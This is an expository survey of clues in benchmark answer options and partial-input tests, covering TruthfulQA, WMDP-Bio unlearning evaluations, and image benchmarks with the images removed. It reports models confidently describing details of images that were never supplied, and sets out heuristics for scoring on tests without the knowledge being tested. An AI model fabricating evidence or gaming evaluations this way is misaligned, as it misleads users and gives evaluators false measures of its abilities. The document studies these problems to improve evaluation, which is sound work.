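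In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed how well two simple rules could pick the correct answer with the question hidden. The first is to eliminate any option that implies another. For example, if the option that Jesus turned water into wine were correct, the option that water can become wine would also be correct, but only one option can be. The second rule is to pick the odd one out. On a question about staring at your reflection in a lake, five of the six options involve falling in, drowning, dying or falling in love, and the correct one is that nothing happens.

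The decision tree checks how many options each rule leaves and guesses at random from the smaller set. On a sample of 256 questions, Turner calculated that this would get 79.6% right, compared with 22.4% for random guessing and 80.8% for the best model result at the time. The 79.6% is slightly too high because of a logical error in labelling the questions, and it assumes that someone applies both rules perfectly. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro applied them, still without the questions, the tree got 66.6% right. This is a better estimate of what a model could gain in practice, and it is still higher than the 60% that GPT-4 scored with the questions at its release.

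In January 2025, TruthfulQA's makers released a version with two options per question. They chose each wrong option by hand to express the misconception being tested and, where possible, to match the correct option in length and format. They also argued that earlier results were probably valid, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the original set, so the extra wrong options couldn't have been helping much. This is weak evidence, since random guessing gets 50% with two options and about 22% in the original version. The close correlation between models' scores on the two versions is more reassuring, though a more capable model might also be better at spotting the odd one out.

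The new version still had clues. A negation opens 25% of its true answers and 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues described each answer by six features:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it hedges
- its number of words
- their average length
- how varied they are

They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell true answers from false ones by these features alone, and it classified 68.9% of the answers correctly. Leaving out the number of negations lowered its accuracy to 62.5%, while leaving out any other single feature lowered it by less than one point. A language model trained on the options themselves can do better, and one reached 83% in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*.

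The questions are about popular myths, so the truthful answer is often "no", and the negations aren't necessarily a sign of careless writing. But a model inclined to deny things would gain points without knowing which claims are myths.

Namjoo and colleagues' repair method, Audit-Prune, deletes the pairs of answers that help the classifier most. It gives each pair *i* a score

b(i) = Σ |β(f)| × |Δ(i, f)|

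Here β(f) is the classifier's weight on feature *f*, and Δ(i, f) is the difference between the true and false answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair's answers differ in the same direction as in the dataset overall. A pair gets a high score if only its true answer contains "not", but the negation adds nothing if it is in the false answer instead.

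The program removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, recalculates all the scores and repeats until the AUC is 0.53 or lower. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The full dataset starts at 0.715. The program then puts back any deleted pair that doesn't push the AUC over the limit. Refitting matters because deleting pairs in a fixed order never gets the AUC below 0.58.

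The program kept 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy on them was 52.2%. The accuracy is this low partly because the program chose the pairs to make the classifier fail. A more independent test used 131 new questions with the clues reversed, so that the false answers were longer, hedged more and opened with negations. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers built on language models, first on the full TruthfulQA and then on the cleaned set. Cleaning clearly helped five of them on the reversed questions. The one built on Llama-3.2-3B improved from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still below chance, so it probably still relied on some of the clues. On 131 ordinary questions, cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine.

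Fourteen open models ranked in much the same order on the cleaned set as on the full one, with a correlation of 0.915. Deleting the same number of pairs at random gave an average correlation of 0.961. The clues therefore had little effect on how these models ranked, even if they raised the scores.

The same six features gave an AUC of 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark whose false answers were also written by a model. Length alone gave 0.710, so the true and false answers differed in other ways too. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the AUC was 0.509, which shows that a benchmark can largely avoid these particular clues.

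### The WMDP-Bio case

Clues in answer options matter more when a safety claim depends on the score. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions, written by experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts asked about facts related to weapons or to early steps towards them.

Researchers often use these questions to test unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) both treat a lower score as a sign of more successful forgetting. With four options, random guessing would score 25%.

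A program with no knowledge of biology can do much better than chance by picking the longest option. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP-Bio. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reported 46%, perhaps because they measured length or handled ties differently. Options like "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are also correct most of the time. Gemma 2B, a small language model, chose "All of the above" even when it was the first option.

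Farrell and colleagues tried to limit their tests to questions whose answers the model knew. They kept only the 172 questions that Gemma 2B answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. This rules out most lucky guesses but not the use of clues such as length, because reordering the options doesn't change which one is longest. On 39 of the 172 questions, the model chose the right option in all 24 orders without seeing the question.

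O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models only the answer options, and the models got 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the questions right. All three were right on 405 questions, or 31.81%. If their successes had been unrelated, all three would have been right on only about 14%, so the models were mostly using the same clues.

They were probably relying partly on knowledge of biology. In one item, all four options describe what a certain viral enzyme does, and a virologist could pick out the true description, which is also the longest, without reading the question. In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The results, shown in the table as percent accuracy, suggest that knowledge plays a large part.

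| Training data | All questions | The 405 questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The 405 questions clearly tested some knowledge. The strong filter lowered the score on them by 24 points, and on the rest by less than 9, whereas filtering out biology should have made little difference if the 405 had tested only test-taking tricks. The unfiltered model scored higher on the 405 than on the rest, so its score had more room to fall.

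Given these results, a WMDP-Bio score above 25% does not show that a safeguard left knowledge in place. The strongly filtered model scored 39.9%, which is lower than the 42% to 46% that a program can get by picking the longest option. With the 405 questions left out, the model still scored almost 10 points above chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, so that it could not compare the options. On this test, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing.

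A chance score of 25% does not show that unlearning removed the knowledge. A model that had lost its knowledge of virology but could still take a test would be expected to score higher by using clues in the answer options. When unlearning lowers a model's score to 25%, it may have damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions in general, or at least on this topic. After Farrell and colleagues applied RMU, a common unlearning method, to Gemma 2B, the model answered "A" on 62% of questions, up from 25%. A model that always answers "A" gets roughly a chance score, however much it knows.

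*Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it on 12.4% of WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 62.5% after RMU and 94.2% after another method, NPO. *Leak@k* takes NPO's results as evidence of effective removal, but also reports that the model often produced gibberish. A developer may want the model to decline, but declining doesn't show whether the model could still answer if someone got around the refusal.

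Checking whether the score recovers with further training is more informative. O'Brien and colleagues took models treated with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and trained them further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models' scores quickly recovered, although the text had little to teach them about biological threats, so circuit breaking had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. The filtered models' scores stayed low.

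Unlearning methods usually work from a fixed collection of texts to forget, but the questions also cover material outside it. *SHRED* (2026) searched these texts for long words from the correct answers and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones. Many of the matches were coincidences. A method that perfectly removed everything in the texts could therefore leave a model's accuracy well above 25%, even if the options contained no clues.

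### Option length in medical and image questions

Questions that include an image can still have clues in their answer options. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. They had GPT-5.4 edit 306 items in which the correct option was clearly longer or more specific than the rest, leaving the image, the correct answer and the medical content unchanged. The average accuracy of 17 model configurations fell by 6.58 points after this edit. Accuracy fell by 3.50 points when GPT-5.4 removed giveaway words such as "only" and "never" from wrong options, and by 4.77 points when it evened out details of place or direction that had distinguished the correct option.

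Wang and colleagues checked whether the length edits drew models to the edited options or just made the questions harder in general. After the edits, models chose the lengthened wrong options 9.47 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the questions had only become harder, the new errors would have been spread over both. But the edits may also have made the lengthened options more plausible, so length may not account for the whole effect.

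In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) controlled the length of the answer options. They asked models to choose the right description of a bird, dog, aircraft, car or dish in a photograph, and had GPT-4o write long and short versions of each description. The table gives percentage accuracy for birds, with the species names left out of the options.

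| Model | All options long | All options short | Only the correct option short | Only the correct option long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 62.8 | 45.2 | 92.8 |
| o4-mini | 71.7 | 66.0 | 44.3 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 80.0 |

Atabuzzaman and colleagues compare every result with the scores when all options are long, which makes the bias against short answers look larger than it is. A short description contains less to check against the photograph, so it is harder to recognise as correct regardless of the other options. Compared with their scores when all options were short, GPT-4o lost about 18 points when only the wrong options were long, o4-mini lost about 22, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none. Long wrong descriptions also contain more details that don't fit the photograph, which should have made them easier to reject, so even Claude may have some preference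 for length although its score didn't change. When only the correct option was long, all three models scored at least 14 points higher than when all options were long.

The preference for long options was weaker when the options named the species. GPT-4o's accuracy then differed by 15.5 points between long and short correct answers, down from nearly 48. In a separate test, blurring the photographs made the preference stronger. Models seem to rely on length most when they can't work out the answer from the picture, so a benchmark with long correct options would inflate scores most on its hardest images.

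## Tests that hide part of the input

In a partial-input test, a researcher removes part of each item, runs a system on the rest, and counts how many questions it still answers correctly. This can reveal even clues that nobody has thought of, whereas a rule such as "choose the longest option" only checks for a clue the researcher already knows to look for.

### The procedure

1. Choose what to remove. For the question about how Ostrey paid for its school, a researcher could hide the passage, the question or both, leaving only the four options.
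2. Give the rest to a system, either by prompting an existing model or by training one on items cut down in the same way.
3. Score the system on items that it did not see in training.
4. Compare the score with random guessing, with always giving the most common answer, and with the same system's score on complete items.

To test models without the image, *HumanVQA* (2026) gave them only the text, or added a plain grey image for models that can't run without one. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark of questions about images, also includes a test without the question. In that test, multiple-choice items keep their options, and the prompt for yes/no items only asks for a "yes" or "no".

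When part of the input is hidden, a model's score can come entirely from repeating one answer. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the image model LLaVA got 94% of 300 yes/no questions right with the images and 50% without them. Without the images, it answered "no" every time, which was correct for half of the questions.

In multiple-choice tests, a habit of picking one letter can look like knowledge. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran choices-only tests on an exam for candidates to Ukraine's appeal courts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on 8,128 four-option questions that it could not see, which is above chance. But it picked A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of these questions. The score that a model would get from habit alone is

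Σ q(j) × g(j)

where q(j) is how often the model picks position j, g(j) is how often the correct option is there, and the sum is over the four positions. For Llama this comes to 28.7%, so reading the options gained it half a point at most. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, and its habit score was 25.0%.

Ovcharov also moved the correct option through all four positions on a sample of 400 questions. A model that ignores the content of the options picks each position at a fixed rate, so its accuracies for the four positions must add up to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a very strong position bias, scoring 12.2% when the correct option came first and 65.0% when it came last. But its four accuracies added up to 142.7%, so it was also using the content. Their average, about 36%, is its choices-only score with the position bias removed.

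Repeating a test helps separate the use of clues from lucky guesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three times on 522 visual reasoning tasks with the pictures and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four all three times, so most of the passes were probably lucky. On the Ukrainian exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 was shown the options of each question in eight random orders. It was right all eight times on 1,419 of 11,990 questions, while random guessing would be expected to achieve this on about 0.2 questions (11,990 × 0.25⁸).

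Refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) asks about several views of one scene. Without the images, Gemma-4-31B refused to answer 293 of 300 spatial questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions, while Qwen3-VL-32B refused none. If refusals count as wrong answers, Gemma's score on the spatial questions without images will be close to zero, however many clues the questions contain.

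### Prompting and training

Prompting an existing model with part of each item missing shows how much of its published score could come from clues and prior knowledge. Training a model on the remaining parts shows whether they contain patterns that a model could learn, even if no existing model has learned them. Such patterns matter most for benchmarks with their own training sets, because any model trained on those sets could learn them.

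A model can score much higher from the answer options alone after training on them than when it is only prompted. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, the small language model Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the options, and 41% after training on them. GoldenSwag is a cleaned version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, and was created because prompted models could answer up to 70% of HellaSwag from the options alone. The cleaning lowered the prompted scores, but after training, Qwen3-4B still got 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag from the options alone, so the cleaning had not removed the patterns that a model could learn.

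A low score on either test doesn't show that a benchmark is free of clues. After choices-only training, DeBERTa did about as well as the newer, larger Qwen3-4B on several benchmarks, but it learned nothing on MMLU-Pro, apparently because it couldn't handle ten options. Testing only DeBERTa would have wrongly suggested that MMLU-Pro had no clues.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) prompted 12 models on three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance when shown only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Balepur and colleagues describe these scores as a lower bound because another prompt might raise them. Reasoning before answering significantly improved scores in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the complete items, but in only 15 when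 they saw just the options.

### Hypotheses without premises

The best-known early results come from natural language inference, a task related to question answering. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise, might be true, or must be false. To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, workers read image captions as premises and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. MultiNLI used the same method with premises from fiction, letters and other kinds of text.

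Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used the hypotheses alone to train fastText, a classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of single words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the kinds of text it had trained on and 52.3% on other kinds, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

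Much of this came from the workers' shortcuts in writing. To write something false, they often added "nobody", "no" or "never". To write something that might be true, they added a reason or an adjective that the caption didn't mention. For something that must be true, they made the caption more general, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this. Their example of a true hypothesis about dogs in a field was that there are animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" were two of the strongest clues for that label. Length was also a clue, as half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were in the "might be true" group.

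Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items by whether fastText had got them right. DIIN, one of the best systems of the time, saw both sentences and scored 93.4% on the items that fastText got right and 72.7% on the rest. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on the clues. This is plausible, but DIIN must also have been using something else, because 72.7% is more than twice the chance rate on items where the simplest clues fail.

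In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, the network clearly beat always guessing the most common label. The table gives percentage accuracy for five of the ten.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Best result with both sentences |
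|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote one for each label | 69.0 | 34.3 | 89.3 |
| SPR | A program converted an older dataset | 86.6 | 65.4 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers, turned into statements | 66.6 | 60.0 | 77.3 |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 | 92.2 |
| SICK | Rules that rewrote existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |

On ADD-1, the network just gave every item the most common label, so accuracy alone would wrongly make ADD-1 look like one of the worst datasets. On SPR, the network beat every published system that also saw the premise, although no worker had written the hypotheses to fit a label. One SPR hypothesis is that the judge was aware of the dismissing. A reader would guess that this is true without seeing the premise, because judges usually know what they are doing in court.

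The test became a normal part of releasing an inference dataset, and it still reveals clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) used language models instead of workers to write the hypotheses, and classifiers could again predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses did better on another model's than on SNLI's, which suggests that the models write hypotheses in similar ways.

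In the last comparison in the procedure, a small gap between the two scores points to clues only if the system is good at the complete task. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that in the second of its three rounds of deliberately hard items, RoBERTa scored 43.3% with the premise and 42.6% without it. This doesn't show that the premise is irrelevant, because the items were so difficult that RoBERTa could hardly do the task even with the premise. Trained on the same data, it scored about 86% on MultiNLI.

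### Passages without questions

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, applied the test to reading benchmarks. To hide the question without changing the systems, they replaced it with a random one. To hide the passage, they replaced it with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. They trained and tested each system on these altered items. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for SQuAD, where it gives F1.

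| Dataset | Task | Complete item | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | Fill the gap in the next sentence of a story | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | The same, with a missing verb | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| CNN | Fill the gap in a summary of a news story | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | Fill in a person's name in a related news story | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
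| SQuAD | Mark the answer in a paragraph | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The verb questions had ten options each, so 55.7% without the story is far above chance. The sentence around a missing verb often limits what the verb can be. Surprisingly, the system scored lower with the story, probably because it was fairly weak and the extra 20 sentences hurt its performance more than they helped. The same thing happened on one of the 20 artificial reasoning tasks in bAbI, where the system scored 39% with complete items and 60% with only the passages. Such results depend partly on the system, so they are poor estimates of how far the dataset can be answered from partial input.

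Kaushik and Lipton considered CNN the best designed of the fill-the-gap datasets, because hiding either the passage or the question lowered the system's accuracy by at least 39 points. One reason could be that CNN's makers had replaced all the names with codes, so a system couldn't use what it had learned about a particular person. Still, the system was right 38.3% of the time with the passage alone. A CNN passage mentions 26 people, places and other entities on average, so picking one at random would be right about 4% of the time. The system had therefore learned a good deal about which entities news summaries tend to mention.

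They also praised SQuAD, where their system scored almost nothing without the passage. But that system had learned only from SQuAD and had to mark its answer in a string of random words. Language models can now answer many SQuAD questions from memory, as *Knowledgeless Language Models* found. A partial-input score applies only to the system and dataset tested, so a benchmark that passed the test in 2018 needs testing again with newer models.

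Researchers can also remove only part of a passage. In the Children's Book Test, a version of the system that saw only the last of the 20 sentences scored about the same on names as it did with all 20 (22.8% and 22.6%), but almost seven points lower on common nouns. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that anyone who publishes a dataset or a new system report question-only and passage-only scores. Without these scores, readers may not be able to tell whether a new system is better at connecting questions with passages or only at guessing from the passage.

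### Answer options without the question

*Answer Matching* applied choices-only training to a range of current benchmarks. It trained Qwen3-4B on a benchmark's own training set if there was one. Otherwise, it split the test questions randomly into two halves, trained on one and tested on the other. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only, after training | Share of the room above chance |
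|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMMU-Pro consists of college-level questions about images, so here the model saw neither the question nor the image.

The raw scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro are almost the same, but MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of four, so a guesser would do much worse on it. One way to allow for this is to divide the gain over chance by the largest possible gain:

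share = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For MMLU this is (0.39 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.19, and for MMLU-Pro it is (0.41 − 0.10) / 0.90 ≈ 0.34.

These shares are only an illustration. They would equal the proportion of questions the model solved from clues if it were certain about those and guessed at random on the rest. In practice, clues often just narrow the choice. A model that could rule out five of the ten options on every question would score 20%, giving it a share of 11%, without fully solving any question.

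MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder than MMLU, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of its additional wrong options. The study suggests that this may have added clues. The choices-only score was 61% on an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options were all written by a language model, compared with 39% on MMLU itself. Some clues are obvious, as in one MMLU-Pro chemistry question where nine options are numbers followed by the unit J/K and the correct one is 0 without a unit.

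### Visual benchmarks without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of the time (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six image and video benchmarks with the images and videos removed. The prompts did not mention that anything was missing, and most still asked for an answer based on the image or video. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the full items.

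Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that didn't exist, and on average the models they tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details that fit its answer.

The 70% to 80% figure is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, and it includes lucky guesses. On a yes/no benchmark, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random without them. The table corrects both of GPT-5.1's scores for chance on three of the benchmarks.

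| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Random guessing | Accuracy kept | Accuracy above chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (30 college subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% | 63% | 45% |

Even with this correction, the model keeps about half of its advantage over guessing when the images are removed. But the correction does affect one of the study's main claims. Asadi and colleagues report that, for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was larger than the amount that the images added. This no longer holds for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro once the accuracy expected from guessing is subtracted, because the model scored 22.9 points above guessing without the images and gained another 28.1 with them.

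They also trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading image models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training. The radiologists had not studied similar questions as the model had, so the result is a poor measure of how radiologists compare with AI. But it is strong evidence that the wording of the questions and options contains patterns that predict the answers.

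Other visual benchmarks are much harder to answer without the images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the images, but only 5% to 9% without them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) studied questions in ten domains, including X-rays, street signs and documents. The images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 points, depending on the domain.

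Ahmed and colleagues also give a reason why ordinary training does little to stop a model from ignoring images. Training penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H be the uncertainty that remains about the answer, in bits. The lowest average penalty that a model can reach is H(A | Q) if it ignores the image and H(A | Q, V) if it uses it. The difference,

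H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose that the image always settles a yes/no question. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely from the wording alone, using the image saves one bit per question. If the wording makes "yes" 90% likely, it saves only 0.47 bits. The more the wording gives away, the less a model gains in training from looking at the picture. This shows that ignoring images can be cheap, but not that a given model does it.

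Training sets also seldom contain questions with the image missing, so models don't learn to decline to answer them. Ahmed and colleagues added training examples with blank or wrong images, for which the right response was to decline. The rate at which ten models answered such questions as if they had suitable evidence fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. The added training also made models decline some questions that came with the right image. A model trained this way would do badly in a blind test, even on a benchmark full of clues, because it would decline to answer.

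### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark makers who run a blind test often tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. To test the effect of these instructions, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro without images, both with and without a note saying that the image had been removed and asking the model to guess and give its reason. The model scored lower with the note on all three benchmarks. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it scored higher without the note in 23, lower in five and the same in two.

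If this holds generally, the usual blind test misses some questions that a model can answer without the image. A benchmark maker might remove every question a model guesses correctly and still leave some that the same model gets right when it responds as though the image were there. In a normal evaluation, models aren't told to guess, so the test without the note is closer to the conditions that produce published scores.

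Asadi and colleagues go further and suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but otherwise makes up an image and, in doing so, draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. They have some indirect support for the patterns, since Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark. But the comparison used only one model, and changes in wording can affect blind scores for more mundane reasons. On 400 of the Ukrainian exam questions, GPT-5.6 scored 52.4% from the options alone with Ovcharov's standard prompt, 47.9% when the prompt called it a guessing task, and 46.3% when the prompt simply asked it to choose one option. Shortening the prompt lowered the score at least as much as mentioning guessing did.

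A sensible blind test would use several prompts, including the one from the normal evaluation, and report all the scores. Asking a model to guess is still useful if it would otherwise refuse to answer.

### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean for comparing a chosen group of models on an existing benchmark:

1. Run each model on the whole benchmark without the images and without mentioning that they are missing.
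2. Remove every question that at least one of the models got right.
3. As an optional extra, train a text-only model on the removed questions and on the benchmark's training set, and remove the test questions that it gets right.
4. Run all the models on the remaining questions with the images.

They used it, without the optional step, to compare GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

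| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro before and after | Gemini 3 Pro before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

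Luck explains a large part of the removals. If three models guessed independently on questions with four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58% of them, and B-Clean would remove all of those. With five options the figure is 49%. On 46% of Ahmed and colleagues' questions, at least one of five models was right without the image, but with that many models a good share of the successes could also be chance. Running each model several times, and removing only the questions it consistently gets right, would keep more of the benchmark.

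The scores after cleaning are also biased downward. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 got 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The procedure kept only questions that every model had answered incorrectly without the image. If a model gives the same answer with the image, it will be wrong again, whereas a random guesser would sometimes be right. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models not used in the cleaning.

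They present B-Clean as a fairer way to rank the models, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two benchmarks. But after cleaning, the two models were only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, so the new order on either benchmark could be due to chance.

Models outside the group may still be able to answer the remaining questions blind. Ovcharov removed the Ukrainian exam questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 got right in at least five of the eight orders. On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

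## What success on part of the input proves

People tend to conclude more from partial-input tests than the evidence supports. They conclude that a dataset is free of artefacts when a model does badly with part of the item missing, and that models' scores on the complete items are meaningless when it does well.

### Patterns that need both parts

A model can fail a partial-input test because it is too weak to learn the pattern, as DeBERTa was on MMLU-Pro. But Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that even a perfect learner can fail on a dataset with a trivial artefact. They made three copies of each SNLI item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A model that sees both sentences can get the answer from the premise, but a hypothesis-only model sees the same sentence with three different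 labels, so it can't exceed 33% accuracy.

A premise-only test would detect this, so Feng and colleagues also designed a version in which neither the premise nor the hypothesis alone reveals the label. They put one code word in the premise (A, C or E) and another in the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the label depends on the combination.

| Premise word | With B | With D | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
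| A | Must be true | Might be true | Must be false |
| C | Must be false | Must be true | Might be true |
| E | Might be true | Must be false | Must be true |

Suppose the premise is "A Animals are running" and the hypothesis is "B Animals are outdoors". Either code word alone, A or B, leaves all three labels equally likely, but together they determine the label. If the items contained only the code words, each word would carry 0 bits of information about the label, while the pair would carry all log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A model could learn the labels for the nine pairs and score 100% without understanding either sentence.

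Such a benchmark is contrived, but shared words work in much the same way. In SQuAD, the sentence that shares the most words with the question usually contains the answer. A program needs both the question and the passage to find that sentence, so question-only and passage-only tests don't detect the clue. Kaushik and Lipton praised SQuAD because programs scored low on those tests.

Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise, which reduced its errors by about 15%. In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the extra noun is "camera". People facing a camera in captions are usually smiling, so the model correctly answered that the hypothesis must be false.

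They call this an artefact because the noun looks useless to a person. That seems right for "camera", but less so for another of their examples, where the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. The word "train" is some evidence of toys, so part of the gain may come from sensible guessing from a fragment of the premise.

### Models that could ignore the premise

A model that can answer from part of the input may not rely on that shortcut when it sees the whole input, so success on part of the input doesn't prove that the full score comes from shortcuts. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the situation to training a person on items that contain clues. Someone who sees only half of each item has to use the clues, but someone who sees everything may still learn to do the task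 properly.

They trained RoBERTa on SNLI, where it scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. Then they picked items that a simple model or the hypothesis-only model had labeled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. One hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field, so the hypothesis is false. In the new premise, she sits on the ox as it crosses the Sahara.

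The hypothesis stayed the same, so a model that relied on it alone would keep giving the old label. On average, RoBERTa gave the new label for 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items. It scored about 75% on another 300 items from a related task, judging whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely.

The paper reports that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time when the label changed from "might be true" to "must be true". Added details were one of the clues to "might be true", and the model may have kept associating them with that label. A detailed hypothesis is also harder to confirm than to contradict, so the clue may not fully explain the low accuracy. Either way, the results show that RoBERTa uses the premise, but not that it always does.

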